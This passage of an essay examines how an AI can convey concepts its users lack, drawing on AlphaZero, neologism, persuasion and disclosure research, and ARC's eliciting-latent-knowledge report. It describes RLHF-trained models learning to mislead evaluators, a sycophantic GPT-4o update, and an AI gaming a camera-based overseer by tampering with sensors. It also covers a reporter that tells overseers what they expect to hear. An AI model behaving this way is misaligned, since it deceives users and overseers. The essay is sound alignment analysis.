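| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' overall score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pushed pawn leaves the black king weak enough that White can later sacrifice the queen. On new puzzles for this concept, the same grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four.

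The sample is tiny, and no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, although the student networks did. So the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players this good look for strange moves anyway. The reported standard error also seems too small. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and increased by 11 puzzles in total, the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, compared with seven using the paper's figures.

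Matching moves is also a crude test of whether someone has a concept. The longer first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), mentions players who brought up AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They had seen the idea but didn't trust it, and they scored the same as players who had missed it.

I find it most interesting that the researchers couldn't say what they had taught. They admit that it is unclear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. If the grandmasters did learn something, they learned it from examples, as children learn the word "dog". An AI could do some of this in the ward by laying out thirty fever cases in order and letting the superintendent see which nurse had gone from bed to bed. But a grandmaster brings decades of chess to each example, and the superintendent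 might still blame a bad smell for each of the thirty cases.

### Inventing words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines should coin words to communicate with each other, as people already do. Two chess grandmasters can discuss a game quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin". But nobody has a word for whatever pattern led AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to the move that astonished commentators in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A good new word would be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

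People are also less likely to assume that they already understand a new word. When researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word makes it easy to forget that what the unit tracks may differ from what we mean by sentiment. The superintendent could have the same trouble with his old word "infection". He would be less likely to misunderstand "microbe", which the surgeon Charles-Emmanuel Sédillot proposed in 1878 for this purpose.

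The authors acknowledge that having a word for something is different from understanding it. They require that the concept be within the learner's reach, and borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what he can do with help. This is why Schut and colleagues worked with world champions. "A living thing too small to see" is probably in the superintendent's zone, because he knows of very small living things. Even with help, he probably couldn't yet understand how his patients' bodies come to resist a fever they have already had.

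A new word for a machine concept can be useful even if ordinary language can already explain the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that a description may always be possible, but they say it could be long and clumsy. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a reply to the objection that we already have all the words we need. On that view, if a concept can be explained at all, ordinary language is enough, and if it can't, a new word won't help.

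This is a good reply, but it makes the claim in their title look too strong. By this argument, people learn the concept from the description or the examples, and a new word saves time and combines well with other words. Once the superintendent has understood a paragraph about living things that multiply in the body, the word "microbe" lets him use that idea in the next sentence.

Experiments since then have mostly taught new words to machines. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a word to Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. The training examples paired requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer" with answers of the intended kind, such as very short or flattering ones. Across seven concepts, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal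 behavior to that of the training examples.

They then asked the model what its new words meant, and replaced the words in the prompt with its answers. Long descriptions, which a stronger model had condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, achieved 83% on average, but the description of a word that made the model say "like" more often achieved only 32%. The best single-word synonyms achieved 39%. So ordinary language did nearly as well as the new words when it could run to a paragraph, and much worse when it had to be equally short. Both sides of the argument should have predicted roughly this result.

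Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. A person who read "lack" in an explanation would not know it meant "brief". This is worrying because the AI would be using an English word in a way that works on other models but misleads its user.

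*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. The test favored plain English because the researchers had produced the training examples with those same instructions, so English could already express the concepts.

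A fairer test needs a concept that people don't have, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues included something close to one. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality that readers can't see directly. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, against 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But they taught the word only to Gemma, not to people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) even deliberately ties bad behavior to a new word that users can't type. I haven't found an experiment that tests whether people can learn to use a word for a machine's concept, which is what the original argument most needs.

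### When teaching costs more than learning did

Even if all of these methods worked, there might still be too much to teach. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems honest about what they know.

A modern AI learns by gradient descent, which makes a very large number of small adjustments to a network, each slightly improving its predictions. People learn by considering arguments, running experiments and changing their minds in ways they can follow, which ARC's report loosely calls doing science. AI assistants could speed this up enormously, but there is no particular reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. For some kinds of knowledge, gradient descent may need far less. Christiano and colleagues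 therefore argue that an AI able to teach us everything a model knows could plausibly take much more computation to train than the model itself did.

Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might predict how a protein folds without being able to say why. Training a system that could also explain each fold might cost much more. If biologists came to rely on such predictors, people might know nothing about the predictors except that they are usually right.

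The extra cost matters because somebody will build the cheaper system if training an honest AI costs ten times as much. ARC therefore wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of ordinary training.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can tell a plausible story in which it fails. They don't claim to have shown that teaching takes this much work. The chess study offers some evidence in both directions. Once Schut and colleagues had found a good concept, an early version of AlphaZero learned it in 50 passes over a small set of positions, reaching a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. But the student was the same kind of network as the teacher, and the researchers first had to search through a great many useless vectors. The grandmasters spent hours on three or four concepts each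 and still missed more than half the puzzles.

Other people have already done the science on microbes and written it down in language the superintendent could learn. Teaching him would take the AI almost no effort, though he would need to spend some evenings studying. A user who asks about something only the AI has worked out has no textbook to learn from.

ARC's report offers one hope for that user. People wouldn't have to rediscover what the model knows from scratch, because they could watch it make its predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe. Working out the rules unaided might take us tens of thousands of years, but if we could study the code, the match between its parts and the things we know might "click into place" within a few years. They aren't willing to rely on this, because they can't yet describe how anyone would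 tell that the match was correct.

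## How the choice of simplification can steer the user

An AI that has no time to teach the missing concept has to simplify, and it can usually do so in more than one way. In the ward, it could tell the superintendent either of two things tonight:

- "The fever is a poison carried on hands."
- "The fever comes from tiny living things that pass from the sick to the well."

A user who hears about a poison on hands will put out washbasins, but he won't have learned that the thing is alive and multiplies. Telling him instead about living things that pass from the sick leaves out how they travel, and he will move the fever patients into rooms of their own, each with a separate nurse.

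Suppose both measures stop everything that travels on hands and nothing that travels in water, so either one leaves the 6% risk of fever from the earlier calculation. The two sentences are equally good if we judge them only by the risk of fever. But washing in chlorine cracks the nurses' skin, while isolation uses up rooms and leaves frightened patients alone. The superintendent might have a firm view about which is worse if he knew he had a choice. He doesn't know, because each sentence makes one remedy obvious and he can't compare it with the full account, so whoever picks the sentence more or less picks the remedy for him.

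### Why silence usually gives a seller away

Economists have studied a listener in a similar position, a buyer who depends on the seller for information about the goods. The seller has to prove whatever he claims, so he can't lie, but he can leave things out. The standard prediction is that he will reveal everything. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) derives this step by step. A seller with the best goods will prove it, because the buyer then buys the most. A buyer who sees no proof can infer that the goods are not the best, so a seller with the second-best goods has a reason to prove how good they are. The same reasoning continues down to the worst goods, so a sensible buyer treats any silence as bad news.

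An experiment in *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) shows what the argument depends on. The goods have high or low quality and may have an extra feature that is useful only if the quality is high. The seller gets $4 per unit, whatever the goods are like. The table shows the buyer's payoff.

| Units bought | Low quality, with feature | Low quality, no feature | High quality, no feature | High quality, with feature |
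|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

If the buyer knows that the feature might exist, the seller reveals everything, as before. But suppose the buyer has never heard of the feature and assumes the payoffs for goods without it. A seller whose low-quality goods have the feature can truthfully say "low quality" without mentioning it. The buyer then takes two units instead of one, so the seller earns $8 instead of $4, and the buyer gets 8 when he could have had 14. He can't infer anything from the seller's silence about the feature, because he doesn't know it might exist. A seller whose high-quality goods have the feature will mention it and sell four units instead of three. So an unaware buyer tends to hear about a new concept when mentioning it benefits the seller.

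Even if the superintendent knows that the AI leaves things out, this won't help him much, because he has no idea whether the omission favors basins or separate rooms. The buyer who knows about the feature can correct for silence about it because he knows which way the silence would sway him.

The experimental support for the theory is mixed. Participants played 15 rounds in which only quality mattered, and before the 16th the experimenters told either both players or only the seller about the feature. In the 2017 draft, full disclosure was less common when the buyer was unaware, but the difference was only marginally significant. Li and Schipper (2025) report results that fit the prediction, but a closer look showed that these arose because sellers, less cunning than the theory assumes, naively brought up the feature and confused buyers. For an honest AI, the confusion may be the more useful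 finding, since it suggests that merely mentioning an unfamiliar concept can make the listener worse at deciding. Even aware players don't always disclose fully. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) found that disclosure was almost complete only when the players moved in sequence and disclosure was cheap.

Sometimes nobody who knows about a possibility has a reason to mention it. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider someone hiring a contractor who knows more about the job than she does. If it has never occurred to her that the job might be very expensive, a contractor with high costs will tell her, because otherwise her offer won't cover them. But if it has never occurred to her that the job might be cheap, no contractor will tell her, because one with low costs is happy to be overpaid and one with high costs would look worse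 by comparison.

### What a listener reads into a new concept

The ward AI's choice of what to mention affects the superintendent even though the AI isn't selling anything and may want exactly what he wants. *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) introduces a game that helps to show this. In the game, a decision maker knows of only some of the things that could happen, and an announcer who knows of all of them can mention others before the decision.

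In the version Heifetz and colleagues analyze, both players always receive the same payoff. The decision maker has heard of only one state of the world, in which going left pays 3. In a second state, going middle pays 5 and left pays nothing. In a third, left pays 2. Going right pays 2 in every state. If the announcer mentions only the second state, a careful decision maker goes middle, because he reasons that the announcer wouldn't have brought it up if the first state were certain. So if the announcer knows the first state is certain but mentions the second for completeness, both players get 0 instead of 3.

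The superintendent would reason the same way. If the AI adds that sickness can also travel in water, he will assume it suspects his well, and he may use the week's coal to boil water and put off buying basins. So a more complete reply could lead him to a worse decision than a shorter one would. The AI can prevent this by also giving the proportions, for example that nine cases in ten come from hands and one from water.

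### Persuading someone with facts he already has

A persuader can steer a listener without hiding any facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study someone who offers a new interpretation of data the listener has already seen. The listener compares the interpretations he has heard and adopts whichever makes the data most probable.

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor assumes that a single probability of success governs all five, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n relevant attempts, the forecast for the next one is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur says that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Counting only those raises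 the forecast to 4/5, or 80%.

The investor then checks which story fits better. If θ is the probability of success, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is

- one probability throughout: ∫ (1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%
- a fresh start after two failures: ∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8.3%

The entrepreneur's story is false in this example, but it fits five times better because she chose the breaking point after seeing where the failures ended. The figures would be the same for a ward that had two weeks of fever followed by three without. Anyone who had changed something after the second week, even an irrelevant change such as new curtains, could claim credit for ending the fever.

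There is a limit to what such a persuader can achieve. If a story makes the data a sure sign of something rare, it also makes the data improbable, so the listener will reject it. Let p be his prior belief in some claim, and f the probability his current theory gives to the data. Since a new story has to fit at least as well, the most it can raise his belief to is

p / f

or certainty if this is more than 1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the case of a man who thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and whose own theory gives a fund's high returns a probability of 35%. A broker can get him to 57% (0.20/0.35) but no further.

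This limit protects the superintendent least just when he needs it. The worse his own theory explains the data, the smaller f is, and the further a new story can shift his beliefs. When the AI tells him that there is no such thing as miasma, it removes the theory that any rival explanation would have had to beat. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's extreme case, a listener with no way to interpret the data accepts any story he is willing to consider. The superintendent is close to that condition just after an honest correction, which is when the AI gives him the simplification.

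Their model assumes that listeners can't invent interpretations themselves and don't discount those of a biased persuader. Many people do discount them, but relaxing that assumption leaves the main results roughly intact. The other assumption fits the superintendent exactly, since he lacks the concept he would need to invent an interpretation. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that finding a persuasive way to frame public facts is computationally very hard in the worst case. Worst cases may be rare, but if the search is hard, whoever can search longer has an advantage, and that will usually be the AI. An AI also talks to each user separately, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders do better with private messages tailored to each listener than with one message for everybody.

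Good records offer some protection. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) considers a sender who changes a listener's beliefs about what causes what by revealing another variable. The sender can deceive the listener about the direction of a cause only if the listener's existing data fit both directions. If the superintendent has noted only that stench and fever occur together, a persuader can tell him that the stench causes the fever or that feverish patients cause the stench. No further detail will persuade him of a direction his records already rule out.

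### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Those results concern idealized listeners. The best-known experiments on real ones are by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who tested whether a metaphor changes what people want to do about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), they first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading, and to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it. Other participants read a report on crime in an imaginary city, which called crime either a virus or a beast but was otherwise the same. Those whose report called crime a beast were about 18 to 22 percentage points more likely to propose enforcement, such as more police. The differences between political parties and between men and women were only 8 or 9 points.

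This is much like the choice between "poison" and "living things" in the ward. If the effect were reliable, it would be alarming, because one word would have mattered more than party. But *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), by other researchers, reported four experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to understand one of the answer options differently since 2011. They reported that the effect appeared in new data, and also in another laboratory's data once they accounted for current attitudes to crime.

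The reply is reasonable, because the researchers surveyed people again about how they understood the options. But the researchers chose this interpretation after seeing the results, which is also why the entrepreneur's story fits so well. The experiments suggest that a single metaphor has a small effect that depends on the question and the time, and perhaps no effect in many settings.

The superintendent is probably easier to steer than these participants, who already had opinions about crime and knew what police and schools do. The metaphor only framed a report full of other facts, whereas the AI's sentence would be nearly everything the superintendent knows about the cause of the fever.

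### When steering is manipulation

Some steering is unavoidable, so it can't all be manipulation. Suppose three AIs each tell the superintendent that the fever is a poison carried on hands, without mentioning separate rooms. The first chooses this explanation because the hospital's owner wants the rooms for paying patients. The second has no view about rooms, but talks about poison because earlier users rated such answers highly. The third thinks this is the clearest way to explain what matters.

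*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in their decision-making. By this definition, only the AI serving the owner manipulates the superintendent, because it has a hidden aim and exploits his inability to think of the alternative.

Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is marked by carelessness and doesn't have to be hidden or meant to mislead. A manipulator wants his influence to work, but doesn't choose his method because it would show the other person good reasons. On this view, the AI that goes by ratings is manipulative too. It uses the word "poison" because the word works on people, and it would have used a worse explanation if that had worked better.

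It seems wrong to ignore motives and define a manipulative reply as one that leads him to a choice he wouldn't have made with the full account. By that definition, all three AIs are manipulative if he would have preferred separate rooms, and none is if he would have preferred basins, not even the one that was working for the owner. The definition does identify the cases in which he loses something, though.

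Klenk's definition is the most useful of these for AI, because an AI's intentions are hard to establish and an AI can become good at choosing words that influence users without having a hidden aim.

### How training on approval favors persuasive answers

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare or rate answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Usually it also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Write r for the average approval of an answer and β for the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best balance between the two, the odds between answers A and B change like this:

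P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the model is initially equally likely to say "poison on hands" and "living things that pass from the sick". Superintendents approve of the first 70% of the time and the second 60%, perhaps because a poison sounds more like miasma. With β = 0.05, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the model says "poison on hands" 88% of the time. With a weaker penalty of 0.02, it does so more than 99% of the time. A small difference in approval has nearly eliminated one of two equally accurate explanations, although nobody wanted to promote basins.

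Wen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval for two tasks, answering questions about a text and writing programs. Evaluators who had a few minutes for each answer found the trained models more convincing, but the models weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. With more time, these evaluators could have caught many of the errors, but the superintendent couldn't, because he has nothing to check the answer against.

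In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had restrained flattery. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to make up, yet rated the flattering answers as better. Rewarding approval can therefore favor answers that leave users worse off, even in an ordinary quarrel where they have all the concepts they need.

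Training directly for persuasion has a similar drawback. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that further training could make models up to 51% more persuasive about politics, but that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

An AI may not need to understand its listener to steer them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 persuaded people more successfully than human persuaders did, but the difference was significant only when the persuaders were told about the other person's state of mind. The paper suggests that o3 may have learned to associate long, informative messages with reward, without understanding why it helps to find out what the listener thinks. Both o3 and the human persuaders succeeded with methods that would have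 failed on a perfectly rational listener. These results don't show that approval training caused o3's success, but they are consistent with an AI steering people without planning to.

### Warnings and rival simplifications

The AI could say that its sentence is a simplification and explain when it will fail: "Think of it as a poison on the hands. If someone falls ill although everybody has washed, this picture has misled you, so ask me again before you punish a nurse." This is better than a vague disclaimer because the user can recognize the situation it describes. Nobody could have given Semmelweis such a warning before eleven women died in October 1847, because nobody had the fuller theory, but the AI has it. The warning doesn't address the rooms, though, so the user can follow it faithfully and never learn that he had a choice.

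Offering both sentences deals with that more directly. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people who saw crime described as a beast and as a virus, side by side, matched a policy to each metaphor. They chose an enforcement policy for the beast 87% of the time, which suggests that people can tell what a metaphor implies when they see it next to an alternative. However, they had been asked to do the matching, and the superintendent might conclude that the AI can't decide whether the fever is a poison or an animal.

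So the AI should explain the practical consequences of each picture: "Both pictures describe the same thing. One would lead you to try washing and the other separate rooms, and either would prevent about as much fever. Washing is hard on the nurses' hands, and separate rooms are lonely for the patients." He understands every part of this and can weigh it better than the AI can, so his lack of the concept no longer determines his choice, at least between these two remedies.

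It would be riskier to rely on competing AIs to supply the rival explanations. Competition sometimes helps, as in one economic model where it leads insurers to tell customers about risks they hadn't thought of. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes persuaders towards stories that fit past data too well. Even a persuader who wants the listener to reach the right conclusion may do better with a false story that leads to it, because a rival could offer a story more convincing than the true one. Two AIs trained on approval might each give the superintendent a neat explanation of last month's fevers that is little help with next month's.

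### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to lie or to intentionally create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing. It allows Claude to choose what to emphasize, and to answer within a framework when the context makes clear that Claude isn't endorsing it. So Claude could explain what miasma theory says about drains to someone who asked about the theory, but it couldn't tell the superintendent that "the miasma clings to the hands", because he would take this as confirmation that miasma exists. "Think of it as a poison" is easier to defend because it presents the poison as an analogy. The constitution also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, a test that the AI working for the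 hospital's owner clearly fails.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and selective emphasis can count as steering.

A sensible reading of the rule about withholding is that the AI must include whatever would change the superintendent's decision. On that reading, it should mention the rooms but can leave out how microbes divide. A literal reading would forbid every simplification in the ward, because the whole theory of microbes would materially change his understanding.

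Both documents rely on words like "intentionally", "deliberately" and "agenda", so they deal well with an AI that hides the rooms to please the owner, but less well with one that says "poison" because training made it likely to. The second AI could comfortably disclose its reason, because as far as it can tell, it chose the explanation for being clear.

### Comparing the people he might have become

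In an appendix to ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues propose a way to judge an influence without knowing how it works or what anyone intended. They imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill by someone who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them, and he can look back over his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

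He could ask an honest AI whether the advertisement manipulated him. But ARC mostly works on narrow elicitation, which covers only questions whose meaning is already clear to the person asking. A clever plan and random noise look the same to someone who can't follow the mechanism, so a narrow answer won't help him tell them apart.

Christiano and colleagues therefore have him compare what he would have believed after seeing different advertisements. Before he saw this one, he could have seen many others, and he had no strong preference among them. The AI predicts what he would have believed after each. If nearly all these versions of him think that a life of paperclips is a bad idea, and only the one who saw this particular advertisement disagrees, he has grounds to distrust that version's conclusion. The method depends on subtle manipulation being rare by default, because producing it requires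 somebody to choose very carefully what he sees.

In the ward, the AI could predict what the superintendent would do after each of 20 explanations that he would have found equally acceptable beforehand. If 19 would lead him to choose basins or separate rooms and one would lead him to buy the owner's patent air purifier, the AI shouldn't use that one. If 10 would lead him to choose basins and 10 to choose separate rooms, the comparison doesn't show which remedy is right. But it does show that his choice depends on the wording, which is a good reason for the AI to offer him both remedies.

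The comparison can also reject the best explanation, because the exception may be the one that leaves him understanding more. Suppose that 19 of the twenty explanations leave him thinking only about hands, and one makes him see that he should boil the water too. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the ordinary one. They conclude that the average should be presumed right unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one atmosphere is the closest to those people have always lived in. For the superintendent, the argument would have to be that this one explanation teaches him more truths. He can't judge that yet, so someone who understands microbes would have to judge it for him.

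The AI also faces a practical difficulty, because it has to say what a person would have thought after something that never happened. According to ARC's report, it is unclear whether anyone can get reliable answers to such questions, especially when the influence comes from another clever agent that was choosing among many options.

### If no framing is neutral

No way of putting things is neutral. Even listing the basins before the rooms may favor the basins. But some framings steer more than others, so it still makes sense to accuse an AI of steering. Telling him about both remedies leaves less to the AI's choice of words than telling him about one. A test can compare explanations with each other, without a neutral one as a standard. An AI that has to favor something can favor what he has said he cares about, and tell him that it is doing so.

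Another possible standard is whether he would endorse the AI's choice once he had learned about microbes. This avoids the problem of his present ignorance, but an AI could secure his endorsement by choosing what to teach him. If it steered him to basins and then taught him about microbes using only examples about hands, he would agree that basins were the obvious answer.

Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by separating the person who judges an outcome from the people living in it. An AI then gains nothing by making the people in that outcome easy to please. Versions of the superintendent who learned about microbes in other ways, such as from a rival's lectures or a textbook, would judge his choice. If they thought he should have heard about the rooms, his own contentment would count for little. If they all approved, the endorsement would be much harder to dismiss, although their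 teachers might all share the same blind spot.

ARC's report accepts that a chain of such judgments can go wrong. It points out that people already take this risk, because they let each day's experiences shape the person who decides the next day. The comparison is fair but limited, because nobody selects most of those experiences for their effect, whereas the AI chooses every explanation the superintendent hears.

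## Checking whether the report reflects what the AI knows

Everything so far assumes that the AI tries to pass on what it knows about microbes, but the superintendent can't confirm that. "The sickness is carried on the attendants' hands" might be the AI's best translation of what it knows, or just a sentence it has learned he will accept. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues gave the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to the underlying problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows, even where a human would believe something else.

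### The SmartVault

Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its locks and other devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI looks for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

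This goes wrong because people see only the footage. If a series of actions swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, the footage looks excellent. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable AI can find ways around them.

The predictor must contain some information about the swap, because it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering. The proposal is therefore to give the network a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will answer just as truthfully about cases they can't follow.

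### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The **direct translator** works out, from the predictor's own variables, what a person ought to believe about the vault, and answers accordingly.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

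Let the predictor's internal state be z and what people can observe be o. The direct translator computes t(z), and the human simulator computes h(o), the conclusion a person would draw from o. The training labels are also h(o), because people produced them from what they observed. So the human simulator makes no errors in training, and the direct translator's error rate is the share of training cases in which t(z) differs from h(o). If people label only cases they understand correctly, that share is zero and both reporters fit the labels perfectly. The reporters give different answers when somebody fools the camera, but there are no reliable labels for those cases. If the labelers make even a few mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it copies them.

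Penalizing complexity to break the tie would favor the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from one set of variables to the other, but that mapping grows with the predictor and the model of the person doesn't. The problem is probably worse for miasma, because the superintendent's theory fits into a few rules about smell and is easy to simulate, while a translator has to specify which arrangements of microbes, hands and water count as "miasma".

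ARC's report considers several other penalties, such as for computing time or for inconsistent answers to similar cases, and describes a plausible way that training could still produce a bad reporter under each. It raises a similar objection to de Blanc's method of matching two models by how they behave. To the owner, a robbed vault with a doctored camera behaves exactly like a safe one, so the best match for the AI's concept "robbed" would be the owner's concept "safe".

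### Coordinates and diamonds

Translation can work even when the two sets of variables look nothing alike. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The owner has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To translate, the reporter finds the points the diamond occupies and checks which of the owner's values matches them. Whatever the owner infers from "inside the SmartVault" will then be true.

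They admit that they can't say in general what these functions should be, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the owner's variables. With miasma the second step fails, because nothing in reality has the properties the superintendent thinks miasma has.

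The counterexample they call ontology mismatch comes up in the search for better labels. Suppose people could adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage, then use it to label cases they couldn't previously understand. Ideally this model would add new variables, for example about transistors, and keep familiar ones such as "diamond" and "robber". But the best model might drop the familiar variables, or keep them and change their meaning, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

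But a missing variable doesn't show that the concept has failed. A model made only of atoms has no variable for diamonds, but it still represents them as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The AI's model of the ward has no variable for miasma, and no arrangement of its other variables behaves like miasma either. To tell these cases apart, an AI would have to search for a function that makes the user's inferences true, as the one for coordinates does, and report if it found none. The reporters described so far can't report this because they can only fill in the variables the user already has.

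Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's thinking don't resemble any concept people would recognize, than about tidy ones like atoms and solid objects. Searching for a matching function would be much harder in the messy cases, and a failed search would be harder to interpret.

### "Is there miasma in this ward?"

Suppose the superintendent puts this question to both reporters. The human simulator answers from the smell, as he would.

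It is less clear what the direct translator should say, but ARC's report discusses a version of the miasma case in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present. If a poisoner got the guest list and poisoned all ten, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the overseers would. The word refers to whatever normally causes such clusters. This is close to the causal theory of reference, on which "miasma" referred to microbes all along.

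The same report makes a similar point about an ordinary chair. An AI might think of the world as constantly changing fields with no lasting objects. If someone asks it whether this is the chair he sat in a minute ago, it should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is his explanation of why the chair looks the same, and the process usually behind that explanation has taken place. If somebody has swapped the chair for a careful copy, "yes" would be wrong.

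Applied to the ward, this gives the following answers:

| What is going on | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Foul smell, microbes on the nurses' hands | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| No smell, microbes on the nurses' hands | "No" | "Yes" |
| Foul smell, no microbes, poison in the broth | "Yes" | "No" |

The direct translator is clearly the better reporter, because its answers depend on what is making the patients ill. But neither reporter tells the superintendent that miasma doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their setup, in which each reporter has to fill in the superintendent's variable for miasma as either "present" or "absent".

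This does the chair's owner no harm, because he can safely sit down when he hears "yes". The superintendent responds to "there is miasma" by opening a window, so a reporter that says this exactly when the ward is contaminated leaves the risk of fever at 60% by the earlier calculation, the same as if he had never asked. In the third case, the direct translator's "no" is honest, but it gives him no reason to look at the broth.

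ARC wouldn't count any of this as a failure, because it limits itself to narrow elicitation, where the question must be clear to the person asking and the answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. ARC deliberately leaves out explaining new concepts. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the theory is too thin to support unambiguous statements. Deciding what the AI should say about miasma would be a problem more for philosophers than for machine learning.

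### Is the narrow version enough?

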